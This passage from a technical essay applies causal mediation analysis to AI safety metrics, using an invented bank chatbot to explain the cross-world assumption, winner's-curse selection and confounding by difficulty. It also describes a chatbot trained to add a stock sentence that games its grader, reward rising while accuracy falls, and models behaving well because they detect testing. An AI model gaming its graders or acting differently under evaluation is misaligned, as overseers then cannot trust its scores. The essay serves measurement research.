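| An unrecorded common cause of the update and the harm | Wary customers choose the new version, and they also lose less money | Yes |
| An unrecorded common cause of the update and the metric | Customers with simple questions get the new version first, and simple questions get better advice | Yes |
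| An unrecorded common cause of the metric and the harm | Customers who describe a payment vaguely get worse advice and are easier to cheat | No |
| Any common cause of the metric and the harm that the update itself changes | The new version asks more questions, and longer conversations both draw out better advice and give the customer time to think | No |

The controlled direct effect needs only two of these assumptions: no unrecorded common cause of the update and the harm, and no unrecorded common cause of the metric and the harm. Natural effects need all four. Unrecorded common causes of the metric and the harm are a large enough problem to need separate discussion. The problem in the last row is more unusual, because recording the variable that causes it doesn't solve it.

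Suppose the bank logs the length of every conversation. To find the harm on the new version with the old version's grade, it needs both the length the new version would produce, which affects losses, and the length the old version would produce, which affects the grade. The two lengths are correlated, because a chatty customer will tend to have long conversations on either version. But the bank sees only one of them for each customer, so it can't tell how strong the correlation is.

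### The cross-world assumption

The last row of the table stands in for a more abstract condition. The mediation formula requires *Y*(1, *m*) to be independent of *M*(0) among customers with the same recorded characteristics. Among such customers, the grade a customer would have got on the old version must not help predict how they would fare on the new version at a given grade. Statisticians call this the cross-world assumption because *Y*(1, *m*) belongs to a world where the customer gets the new version and *M*(0) to one where they get the old.

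Analysts often treat the cross-world independence assumption as equivalent to the absence of common causes of the mediator and outcome that the treatment changes. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows that this absence is not enough. In its example, knee-replacement surgery improves quality of life partly by letting people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows walking by damaging the natural joint and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Among people without surgery, the gene affects walking speed, but there are no scars. Among people with surgery, it affects scarring, and so quality of life, but it can't affect walking speed because the joint is artificial. The gene therefore doesn't affect both walking speed and scarring in either group. But the people who would have walked slowly without surgery are the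 ones who scar badly with it, so the assumption fails.

Something similar could easily happen at the bank. Suppose the old chatbot gives good advice less often in Spanish than in English, and the update fixes this. Suppose also that only English speakers staff the fraud line behind the new button. On the old version, language affects the advice but makes no difference to losses at a given grade. On the new version, it affects losses but not the advice. An analyst who looks for common causes of advice and losses within each arm therefore finds none. But the customers whom the old version would have failed are disproportionately Spanish speakers, who benefit least from the button, and the mediation formula treats them as typical. The figure of 14.6 is then too low, and the analysis credits the button with too much of the fall in losses. Adjusting for language would correct the estimate.

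No ordinary experiment would reveal the problem. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, consider a trial with four arms that randomises both the treatment and the mediator. The bank would randomly assign each customer to a version and also to good or poor advice. Such a trial can expose an ordinary common cause of advice and losses. To check the cross-world assumption, however, the bank would have to see what grade a customer gets on the old version, then put the same customer through the same conversation on the new version with that grade imposed. But the customer would already have had the conversation once, so the check would work only in a crossover trial that returned people exactly to their starting state. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also notes that no physical experiment can guarantee the assumption.

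Robins and colleagues give bounds on the direct effect that hold without the assumption when the metric and the harm each have two values. On the bank's new version, 30 customers in 10,000 would lose money if their conversation failed, and 8 would if it passed. If the old version would have failed all of those 30 and passed all of those 8, then harm on the new version with the old grades would be 38 per 10,000. If the old version would have done the reverse, harm would be 0. Without the assumption, the natural direct effect could therefore lie anywhere from −19 to +19, and the indirect effect anywhere from −27.8 to +10.2.

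We should expect bounds this wide whenever harm is rare, because a few people in 10,000 could belong to almost any group. Tighter bounds are sometimes available. But the bank's 50 percent figure is precise only because it relies on an untestable assumption, and more conversations would not change that. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting even wide bounds, so that readers can see how much the precise figure depends on the assumption.

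Because its treatment is software, the bank could do something that medicine can't. It could also run the old version on the opening message of each customer who gets the new version, and grade the reply without showing it to the customer. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, show how such a record could be useful. Natural effects can be rewritten as mixtures of controlled effects if some characteristic fixed in advance determines the grade a person would get without the treatment, and the treatment moves grades in only one direction. They call this characteristic a susceptibility marker and don't claim that one exists in most settings.

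A silent replay would come close for a single reply but not for a long conversation, because what the customer writes next depends on what they have just read. The bank would still have to guess how customers whose grades improved would have fared with poor advice.

### How to estimate the effects

The arithmetic above is the whole analysis when there are two grades and no customer characteristics. Real data require statistical models, and the usual procedure has five steps.

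1. Model the metric. Fit a regression that predicts whether a conversation passes from the version and the customer's characteristics.
2. Model the harm. Fit another that predicts losses from the version, the grade and the same characteristics, with a term that lets the effect of the grade differ between versions.
3. For every customer, whichever version they had, use the metric model to predict the chance of a pass on each version, and the harm model to predict the harm for each combination of version and grade.
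4. Combine these predictions into the four cells of the table with 19.0 in its corner, average each over all customers, and subtract.
5. Draw a new sample of customers from the data with replacement, repeat everything, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval. This is called bootstrapping.

The grade must also describe something that happened before the harm. But one review that Schuler and colleagues cite found that more than half of mediation studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time.

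The intervals are wide because harm is rare. With 100,000 conversations in each arm, the bank would expect 190 losses on the old version and 102 on the new one. The 95 percent interval for the total effect would run from about −12 to −5.5 losses per 10,000 conversations, which is good evidence that the update works. The interval for the proportion mediated would run from roughly 20 to 100 percent, because the split depends heavily on the number of losses from failed conversations on the new version, and there would be only 30 of these. A million conversations in each arm would narrow that interval to roughly 40 to 60 percent. Neither interval for the proportion mediated accounts for hidden common causes or for the choice between the two splits.

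### The older method: watching a coefficient shrink

Many analysts still use a simpler procedure, which a paper by Baron and Kenny made standard in social science. They regress the outcome on the treatment, then add the mediator to the regression. The amount by which the treatment's coefficient shrinks is the indirect effect. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) describes a similar calculation, expressed as a ratio, that researchers used to validate surrogates in medicine.

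This procedure gives the same answer as the natural effects if every relationship is linear, the treatment and mediator don't interact, and nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. If any of these conditions fails, it gives the wrong answer.

The problem at the bank is interaction. With arms of equal size, a linear regression of harm on the version gives a coefficient of −8.8, which shrinks to −3.3 when the grade is added. The method therefore attributes 63 percent of the effect to the advice. That figure is a weighted average of 50 and 68 percent, with weights that depend on how many conversations of each grade fall in each arm. In simulations, *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found that the error in the direct effect grew with the interaction.

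Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, poses a second difficulty. Its coefficients change when an analyst adds any variable that predicts the outcome, even one that the treatment doesn't affect. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* explains that the change in a coefficient after adding a mediator therefore reflects both mediation and non-collapsibility.

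In the smoking trial, Rijnhart and colleagues estimated that the programme multiplied the odds of smoking by 0.603, or by 0.682 after adjustment for intentions. The adjustment shrank the regression coefficient, which is on the log-odds scale, by 24 percent. The mediation formula gave 36 percent as the share of the fall in the smoking rate that went through intentions. This distortion is slight when the outcome is rare, as deployment harm usually is, but it would matter if the outcome were, say, a bad grade that a third of replies receive.

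Hidden common causes produce the worst errors. In Chen's counterexample, the update works entirely through the score, yet the coefficient changes sign instead of shrinking to zero. The mediation formula would give the same wrong result with the same data, but it has the advantage of requiring users to state which common causes they have ruled out.

### When the proportion mediated stops being a proportion

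The proportion mediated is a share of the total effect, but it lies between 0 and 100 percent only if the direct and indirect effects point the same way. Suppose better advice lowers the bank's harm by 6 per 10,000, but the button makes customers complacent, which raises harm by 4. The total effect is −2 and the proportion mediated is 300 percent. If complacency raises harm by 8 instead, the total effect is +2 and the proportion is −300 percent, although the advice helps exactly as much as before. If complacency raises harm by 6, the effects cancel and the proportion is undefined. Baron and Kenny's procedure starts by checking for a total effect, so in that case it would stop before testing for mediation.

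Chance can produce the same meaningless proportions when the total effect is merely small. A study of pollutants and liver health, *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, estimated that a dietary score mediated 38 percent of the effect on one liver enzyme, with a 95 percent interval from −66 to 77 percent. The estimated indirect effect was −0.0033 and the estimated total effect was −0.0019, a ratio of 174 percent. The published 38 percent instead summarises thousands of simulated ratios, many with denominators close to zero.

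The proportion is also unstable in samples below 500, according to the review *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*. Even that threshold is far too low for deployment harm, since 500 conversations on the bank's old version would contain about one loss. In the simulations in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, the proportion could still be badly biased in samples of 1,000 when the direct effect was zero or small, as it would be if the metric explained all or most of the fall in harm.

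*The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* faced the same instability with a rare outcome. It averaged the indirect and total effects separately over all the bootstrap samples, then divided the first average by the second. This makes the ratio more stable, but it doesn't help if the effects have opposite signs. The genetics paper *LiMA* recommends looking at the direct and indirect effects separately, which seems better for most safety work. The bank learns more from "The advice prevented about 4 losses per 10,000 conversations, and the rest of the update prevented about 4 more" than from "50 percent".

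VanderWeele has proposed reporting the portion eliminated as a share of the total instead. At the bank, this is the share of the update's benefit that would disappear if every conversation passed with or without the update, or (8.8 − 2) ÷ 8.8 = 77 percent. This number makes sense for a bank that expects to achieve perfect advice by other means, but it doesn't measure mediation, as the example with an unchanged pass rate showed.

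### Interventional effects

Several statisticians have tried to avoid the cross-world assumption by defining different effects. Interventional effects replace each conversation's own old-version grade with a random draw. The bank would look up how often customers of a given kind passed on the old version, then assign passes and fails to similar customers at that rate. If *G*(0) and *G*(1) are draws at the old and new rates, the interventional indirect effect is E[*Y*(1, *G*(1))] − E[*Y*(1, *G*(0))].

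The draw doesn't depend on anything else about the customer, so no link between worlds can affect it. The bank could estimate this effect even if the update changed the length of conversations and length affected both advice and losses, as long as the bank recorded the length. The interventional effects equal the natural effects when all the assumptions behind natural effects hold. Otherwise, the interventional effects may not add up to the total effect.

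Miles argues that interventional indirect effects may not measure mediation. At a minimum, a measure of an indirect effect should be zero when the treatment affects nobody's outcome by changing their mediator. Natural indirect effects meet this standard, but interventional ones can fail it, as a variation on the bank example shows.

Half the customers are cautious and call a relative before paying anyone, so they lose money at the same rate whatever the chatbot tells them. Their conversations always fail before the update and always pass after it. The other half are trusting and lose money 40 times in 10,000 after poor advice and 10 times after good advice, but half of their conversations pass under either version. The bank cannot tell the two kinds of customer apart beforehand. The update prevents no losses through better advice, yet it raises the overall pass rate from 25 to 75 percent.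 The interventional indirect effect assigns grades at random at those rates, so some of the extra passes go to trusting customers, and the effect is ½ × 0.5 × (10 − 40) = −7.5 per 10,000.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already argued that such cases would be extremely unusual, because the people whose mediator changes would have to be entirely different from the people whose mediator affects the outcome. Miles answers that ruling this out is an extra assumption, and that the measure can give the wrong direction for the effect even when the two groups overlap.

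The worry seems realistic for safety work, because training often improves a system's replies to easy cases first, while harm may be concentrated in the hard ones. The cases that improve are unlikely to be entirely separate from those that cause harm, but even partial separation would be enough to inflate the estimate. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts the objection and proposes a different kind of intervention to avoid it.

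Nabi and Benkeser make the more practical objection that hardly anyone would carry out the intervention these effects describe. Doctors don't assign patients random values of a mediator, and a bank would not give customers bad advice at random.

### Separable components

Robins and colleagues propose splitting the treatment instead of intervening on the mediator. In their example, researchers have data from a trial in which some smokers quit, and they want to know how much of the effect of smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in a cigarette don't affect blood pressure. Then "smoking, with blood pressure as it would be without smoking" describes people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. If nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks, researchers can apply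 the mediation formula to the existing trial to predict these people's rate of heart attacks. Once nicotine-free cigarettes go on sale, a new trial can test the prediction.

The bank's update can be split in a similar way, into training and a button. Suppose that the training affects losses only by changing whether the conversation passes, and that the button doesn't affect the grade. The two hypothetical cells of the table then become forecasts for products the bank could release, with 14.6 harms per 10,000 for the button alone and 13.0 for the training alone. If the bank releases the button alone and harm settles at 17, at least one of the assumptions was wrong. This approach avoids having to imagine setting a grade by hand, which is useful because there are many ways to turn a failing reply into a passing one, and they may not protect customers equally.

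The bank only needs to be able to switch one component of the update on and off, as long as that component affects harm only by one route and the rest of the update affects harm only by the other.

These conditions can fail in ordinary ways. Customers who see the fraud-line button may ask the chatbot different questions, and so change the grade. The training may make replies shorter or friendlier, which could affect losses without affecting the grade. The split also does not remove hidden common causes of advice and losses, which would still distort a forecast made from the original data.

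If a single training run improves a model by changing its refusals, tone and accuracy together, the developer may be unable to identify a component of the update that acts only through the metric, let alone release it separately. Nabi and Benkeser observe that the natural effects can then be just as hard to interpret. If the update does have separable parts, the developer can release them in every combination and measure their effects directly, without relying on the mediation formula.

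## How the developer's choice of metric biases the answer

The bank in the worked example had only one rubric, but most developers could choose from dozens of scores, and they seldom choose at random which one to use to explain a fall in harm. The choice can mislead them in four ways. Something else may both improve the score and reduce harm, making the score look like a mediator when it has no effect on harm. The developer may pick the score because it happened to look good in the data. The developer may have trained the system on the score, which can break the link with harm that made the score worth using. The developer may also release only the systems that score well, so nobody finds out how much harm the others would do.

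### When something else improves the score and reduces harm

In an invented example, a payments company updates its chatbot and, in the same update, delays every payment to a new recipient by a day. The delay cuts losses by 40 percent, whatever the chatbot says. The chatbot's replies also pass a safety rubric more often, but passing does not protect customers. One conversation in five is hard, meaning the customer's situation is confusing and the risk of a scam is high.

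| | Easy (80% of conversations) | Hard (20%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before the update | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Pass rate after | 98% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Harm per 10,000 before | 5 | 60 | 16.0 |
| Harm per 10,000 after | 3 | 36 | 9.6 |

The causal diagram has four arrows:

update → score

update → harm

difficulty → score

difficulty → harm

No arrow runs from the score to harm, so the true indirect effect is zero. The total effect is 9.6 − 16.0 = −6.4, and a randomised trial would estimate it correctly.

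Now suppose the analyst knows each conversation's grade but not its difficulty. On the new version, hard conversations make up 15 percent of the passes and 79 percent of the failures. Harm is therefore 8.0 per 10,000 among passes and 29.1 among failures, and good replies seem to protect people. The mediation formula combines these harm rates with the old pass rate: 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 29.1 = 12.2. The indirect effect comes out at 9.6 − 12.2 = −2.6, or 41 percent of the total. (Changing the grades first, as in the bank's other split, gives 53 percent.)

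*Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) traces this error to the back-door path through the hidden cause. An analyst can block the path by recording whether each conversation is easy or hard and comparing only conversations of the same difficulty, which brings the indirect effect to zero. If a classifier labelled 80 percent of easy conversations and 80 percent of hard ones correctly, adjusting for its labels would remove only part of the error, leaving 31 percent "mediated". Sensitivity analysis examines how strong a hidden cause must be to explain away a given result.

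The way developers choose a safety metric makes this bias worse. They naturally look for the score that best separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. Any score that tracks how difficult a conversation is will do well on that test, whether or not improving the score would reduce harm.

Easier traffic can have a similar effect on a before-and-after comparison. If the developer made no update but the share of hard conversations fell from 20 to 10 percent, the old version's pass rate would rise from 80 to 85 percent and harm would fall from 16.0 to 10.5.

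Comparing releases introduces further common causes of test scores and harm. Every conversation in one arm of a trial runs on the same model, so the model's general capability can't explain why some conversations score better than others. Capability can differ between releases, and a more capable model may do better on a safety test and also make fewer harmful mistakes. Developer effort is another common cause, because a company that spends more on safety may raise its test scores and also close more fraudulent accounts.

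### Safety scores that track general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that safety scores can track capability. It combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so by this measure the two safety benchmarks were largely capability tests too. A developer could train a bigger model, see both scores rise and announce progress on safety, which is the practice the paper calls safetywashing.

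Other benchmarks had different correlations with capability. For three tests of social bias, the correlations were between −0.37 and 0.33. Sycophancy got worse as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67. For calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), the correlation depended on the formula. One common measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and another had 0.20.

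Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on details in newer models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, they ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to spotting unsafe records and clearing harmless ones, but 0.16 when it counted only the harmless records. A developer could therefore make R-Judge look like either a capability test or an independent safety test by choosing how to score the same answers. The benchmark's headline score has a worse flaw, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which beats five of 21 real models.

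*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected published trends by type of risk and found that as models grow, some risks worsen, some improve and some stay flat. A developer therefore can't assume either way whether a safety score tracks capability.

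Wang and colleagues also found that, among models with similar capability, the company that built the model accounted for about a third of the variation in rankings on a test of blackmail and leaking, and for more than half on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). We would expect this if some companies work harder on safety than others, but Wang and colleagues make no causal claim.

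None of these studies measured harm in deployment, so they cover only half of the common-cause problem. To be a common cause, capability must also affect harm, which it could do in either direction. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems cause fewer accidents but can do more damage when misused. A score that tracks capability will therefore look more protective against accidents than it is. In a study of misuse, the same score may look useless or harmful even if the behaviour it measures does protect people.

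### Picking the metric that looks best

Suppose a developer tries 20 metrics on the same trial. In this invented case each one truly mediates 20 percent of the fall in harm, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking metric therefore shows about 20 + 1.87 × 15 = 48 percent. In a diagram:

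true share → estimated share ← chance error

estimated share → metric that the developer reports

Nobody outside the company sees the estimates for the metrics it didn't choose. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that a metric is most likely to be chosen when its estimate is unusually high, so the chosen metric's estimate is biased upwards even if every estimate was unbiased before selection. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 20 metrics, the usual 95 percent interval for the chosen one contains the true value only about 60 percent of the time.

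The bias grows with the number of metrics the developer tries. The best of 5 shows about 37 percent, and the best of 100 about 58 percent. The bias is smaller when the metrics' errors are correlated, as they tend to be when the scores come from the same conversations. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would show about 40 percent.

More data reduces the winner's curse, but choosing the metric with the largest estimated indirect effect still tends to favor metrics whose estimates are most inflated by confounding. Suppose ten of the 20 metrics track the difficulty of the conversation and would show 40 percent however large the trial, while the other ten would show the true 20 percent. A developer with unlimited data would pick one of the misleading ten every time.

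Developers may also pick a metric simply because it changed after the update. The estimate of the update's effect on the metric is then too large, and so is the estimate of the indirect effect, which depends on it.

### What developers test and what they publish

Direct evidence that companies choose metrics in this way is scarce, but they do make closely related choices. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users vote between replies from two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that its organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Meta was selecting models rather than metrics, but the arithmetic of the winner's curse is the same. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.)

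A small sample can also mislead careful researchers. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer with seven releases and several metrics to choose from could easily find a strong correlation by chance.

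The choice between versions of a test can matter as much as the choice of test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI included in its report on the o3 model. OpenAI used a version that asks for one correct answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran the version it recommends, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's choice may not have been selective. But in a mediation analysis the choice would determine the result, because a score that is the same for both models can't account for any difference in harm between them.

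There is better evidence that companies leave topics out of their reports. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, because a developer's report scored zero on any topic it skipped, while the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for those topics. The interviews are stronger evidence. One person at a company said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything".

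Outsiders can rarely check the results that companies publish. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Anthropic's system card understates how much safety got worse in some respects, and finds similar weaknesses in documents from OpenAI and Google.

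Companies may not use the scores they publish to guide their work. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies based safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), not on published benchmarks. One interviewee suspected that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. Five people from the researchers' own networks can't represent an industry. But if they are typical, an outsider who tests whether a published score mediated a fall in harm may be testing a score that the developer never tried to improve.

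### When the developer trains on the metric

A score can predict harm well until a developer trains a system to raise the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The bank's rubric shows how this affects a mediation analysis. On the old version, 70 percent of conversations pass, and there are 10 harms per 10,000 conversations that pass and 40 per 10,000 that fail, because advice that passes makes customers check who they are paying.

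Suppose the bank drops the fraud-line button and trains the chatbot on the rubric alone. The chatbot learns to end its replies with a stock sentence about checking the recipient, which satisfies the grader but is skipped by customers. The pass rate rises to 90 percent, but customers' losses don't change.

useful advice → score

useful advice → harm

training → stock sentence → score

Harm stays at 19.0 per 10,000, whereas an analyst who relied on the old link would have forecast a fall of 6. In a randomised trial of the new version, the conversations that pass on that version include the 70 percent with useful advice and the 20 percent with only the stock sentence, so harm among them is 16.7 per 10,000. The mediation formula then attributes a fall of 4.7 to better grades and a rise of 4.7 to some other effect of the update, so the bank might look for a damaging side effect that doesn't exist.

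This violates the cross-world assumption. Among customers whose conversations get the same grade on the new version, those whose conversations would have passed on the old one do much better than the rest, and the formula doesn't account for this difference.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can stop tracking its goal. One, selection for noise, is the same as the winner's curse. The stock sentence is an example of another, causal Goodhart, in which the action taken to raise the metric bypasses whatever tied the metric to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model trained to score answers may reward length, and training on its scores then produces long answers that are no better.

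A separate danger is extremal Goodhart, where the link between score and harm holds over the range of scores the developer has seen but not beyond it. If the bank has only seen pass rates between 60 and 90 percent, it doesn't know what a chatbot must do to reach 99 percent. The chatbot might have to attach warnings to every payment, and customers might stop reading them.

Adversarial Goodhart arises from people or systems with their own goals. Fraudsters who learn which requests the chatbot refuses can reword them, and refusing the old test requests then protects fewer people. If the developer never updates the test set, its scores will not reflect this change.

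*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case of reward diverging from accuracy. Its researchers trained a model on legal questions with a reward based only on surface features of the answers. At three early points in training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. After training, accuracy had dropped on all 16 tasks, to zero on nine of them, largely because the model had stopped giving answers in the required format. The researchers had designed a second score to warn them of this problem. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, almost all answers scored close to 0.99 and almost all were wrong, so the score no longer carried any information.

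Few developers would train on such a crude reward, and training on a metric doesn't always make it less reliable. If the bank's chatbot had learned to give useful advice, the old link would have held. But no amount of data from before the training can show whether the link will hold. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues more generally that a correlation doesn't show whether improving the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation gets stronger.

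### When only the models that pass reach the public

Companies and governments base important release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The harm data therefore come only from models that scored well, which can make a good metric look like a mediocre predictor of harm. Suppose the correlation between safety score and harm would be −0.7 if a developer released all its candidate models. If it releases only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among released models shrinks to about −0.4, because their scores are so similar.

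The link can also reverse. In another invented case, a developer releases a model if it passes the safety test or if experienced testers vouch for it. The testers are right about harm and the test is worthless:

score → release ← testers' judgement → harm

Suppose a developer releases a model if it passes a safety test or if the testers vouch for it. Half of the candidates pass, and the testers would vouch for half of those that pass and half of those that fail. Models the testers trust cause 10 harms per 10,000 conversations, and the others cause 30. Released models that failed the test all have the testers' approval, so they average 10. Released models that passed are an even mix of trusted and untrusted models, so they average 20. An analyst who looked only at released models would conclude that higher scores go with more harm, although scores and harm are unrelated across all the candidates.

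A randomised trial of two versions avoids most of this bias, since it compares systems that are both in use. But if the new version reached the trial only because its score rose, some of the rise may be luck. The developer should run a fresh set of test requests after deciding to release and use the second score in the analysis. It should also keep the scores of the models it withheld, which show how narrow a range of scores the harm data cover, although they can't show how much harm those models would have done.

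### The case for letting the developer choose

Developers have good reasons to choose their own metrics. The bank's engineers trained the chatbot to tell customers to check the recipient, so they know which behaviour should change. A general fraud benchmark might contain no questions about payments. It would then show no improvement, and an outsider who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the benefit did not come from the chatbot's advice.

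Developers also see how people use the system. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees described internal evaluation as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts", while four of the five had never updated their published benchmarks and had no plans to. A test drawn from last month's logs is likely to reflect current harm more closely than questions written two years ago.

These arguments seem right to me only as far as they go... 

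These arguments support choosing a metric before the results arrive, but not afterwards, when the developer knows both how the system works and which scores moved.

### Naming the metric in advance

The simplest protection against choosing whichever metric gives the best result is to preregister the analysis by publishing the plan before the data exist. For the bank, the plan should name the exact version of the rubric, the customer characteristics to adjust for, which of the two splits to report, and what result would count against the metric. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state what would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published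 before the standard, and none gave concrete conditions for falsifying its conclusions.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration works only if the data don't exist yet, whereas anyone can run a released AI model repeatedly until an analysis gives the desired result. A developer could quietly run 20 tests on a finished model and then "preregister" the one that improved. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't out yet. Mediation analysis has one advantage here, because it also needs data on real-world harm, which nobody can collect before the harm occurs. The developer can still learn early which scores rose, but not which of them will appear to explain the fall in harm.

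Preregistration also makes disappointing results harder to leave out. Canale preregistered a pilot study of how model size affects the effort needed to correct four kinds of failure, and had to report that the results for two of them were undetermined. Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage of data collection, but their notes had no independent timestamps and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore call all their analyses exploratory, a standard few company reports meet.

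Naming the metric in advance doesn't control for common causes. The payments company would still have found 41 percent if it had registered its rubric a year ahead. Naming the metric early may even make training on it more likely, since everyone at the company then knows which score matters.

### Splitting the data

A developer that doesn't know which metric to name can use half of the trial to choose one and the other half to test it. With the 20 invented metrics, halving the data raises the standard deviation of each estimate from 15 to 21 points. The highest estimate in the first half is about 60 percent. In the second half, the same metric's estimate averages the true 20 percent, because the chance error that raised it in the first half doesn't carry over. The estimate is also less precise than one from the full trial, with a 95 percent interval that extends 42 points either side instead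 of 29. The developer should also split the trial by user, because two conversations with the same person share much of their chance error.

Statistical corrections can avoid discarding half of the data. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes one that works when the candidates' errors are related, as those of safety metrics usually are. The analyst must know which candidate metrics were considered, so if a developer reports only the winner, nobody else can apply the correction.

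Neither method removes confounding. If a metric correlates with difficulty, it will do so in both halves of the data, so the second half will appear to confirm the result from the first.

### Outside and held-back metrics

If someone else chooses the metric, the developer can't pick one that gives a flattering score. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees thought that safety benchmarks could hold developers accountable in a way that the developers' own model development doesn't influence. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* notes that external tests have sometimes suggested stronger capabilities than the companies' own tests.

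The choice of metric also matters when an outside group makes it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. An outside group could therefore search through metrics for a striking result, so it should name its metric in advance, as a developer should.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies could share full transcripts of their internal tests, which would help evaluators spot misleading results. However, transcripts can contain hazardous information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to share test results that point to weak safeguards. For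 a mediation analysis, outsiders would need harm records linked to individual conversations, which are even more sensitive.

A held-back metric is a test that the developer can't see and so can't train on. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), publishing a test's prompts lets others check it, but also helps attackers and makes it harder to establish that nobody trained a model on the prompts. MLCommons therefore publishes overall results and gives the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Tests also lose their secrecy over time. One benchmark builder interviewed by Li and colleagues gives each dataset an expected expiry date because he assumes that models will be trained on any prompt he shares.

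An outside body could hold a second rubric for whether a customer would notice and understand the bank's advice. If training raises the pass rate on the bank's own rubric but not on this one, the bank should suspect that something like the stock sentence explains the gain. If both rise, the training probably changed more than the wording that the grader rewards. But the second rubric could track the difficulty of the conversation as closely as the first does. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, the bank has to record it well or run an experiment that changes the advice itself.

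## When the intervention changes the measurement and not the behaviour

The bank's stock sentence raised the pass rate because the grader rewarded it. A score can also change without such a sentence. The grader may be more accurate on one version's replies than on the other's, or the new version may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. How this affects a mediation analysis depends mainly on whether the measurement error is the same in both arms.

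### Errors that are the same in both arms

The bank's estimate that better advice accounted for half of the fall in harm relied on every reply being graded correctly. Suppose instead that an AI judge passes 90 percent of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95 percent of bad ones (its specificity). Suppose also that these rates are the same for both versions and don't depend on whether the customer later loses money. Statisticians call this non-differential error.

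| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with good advice | 70% | 90% |
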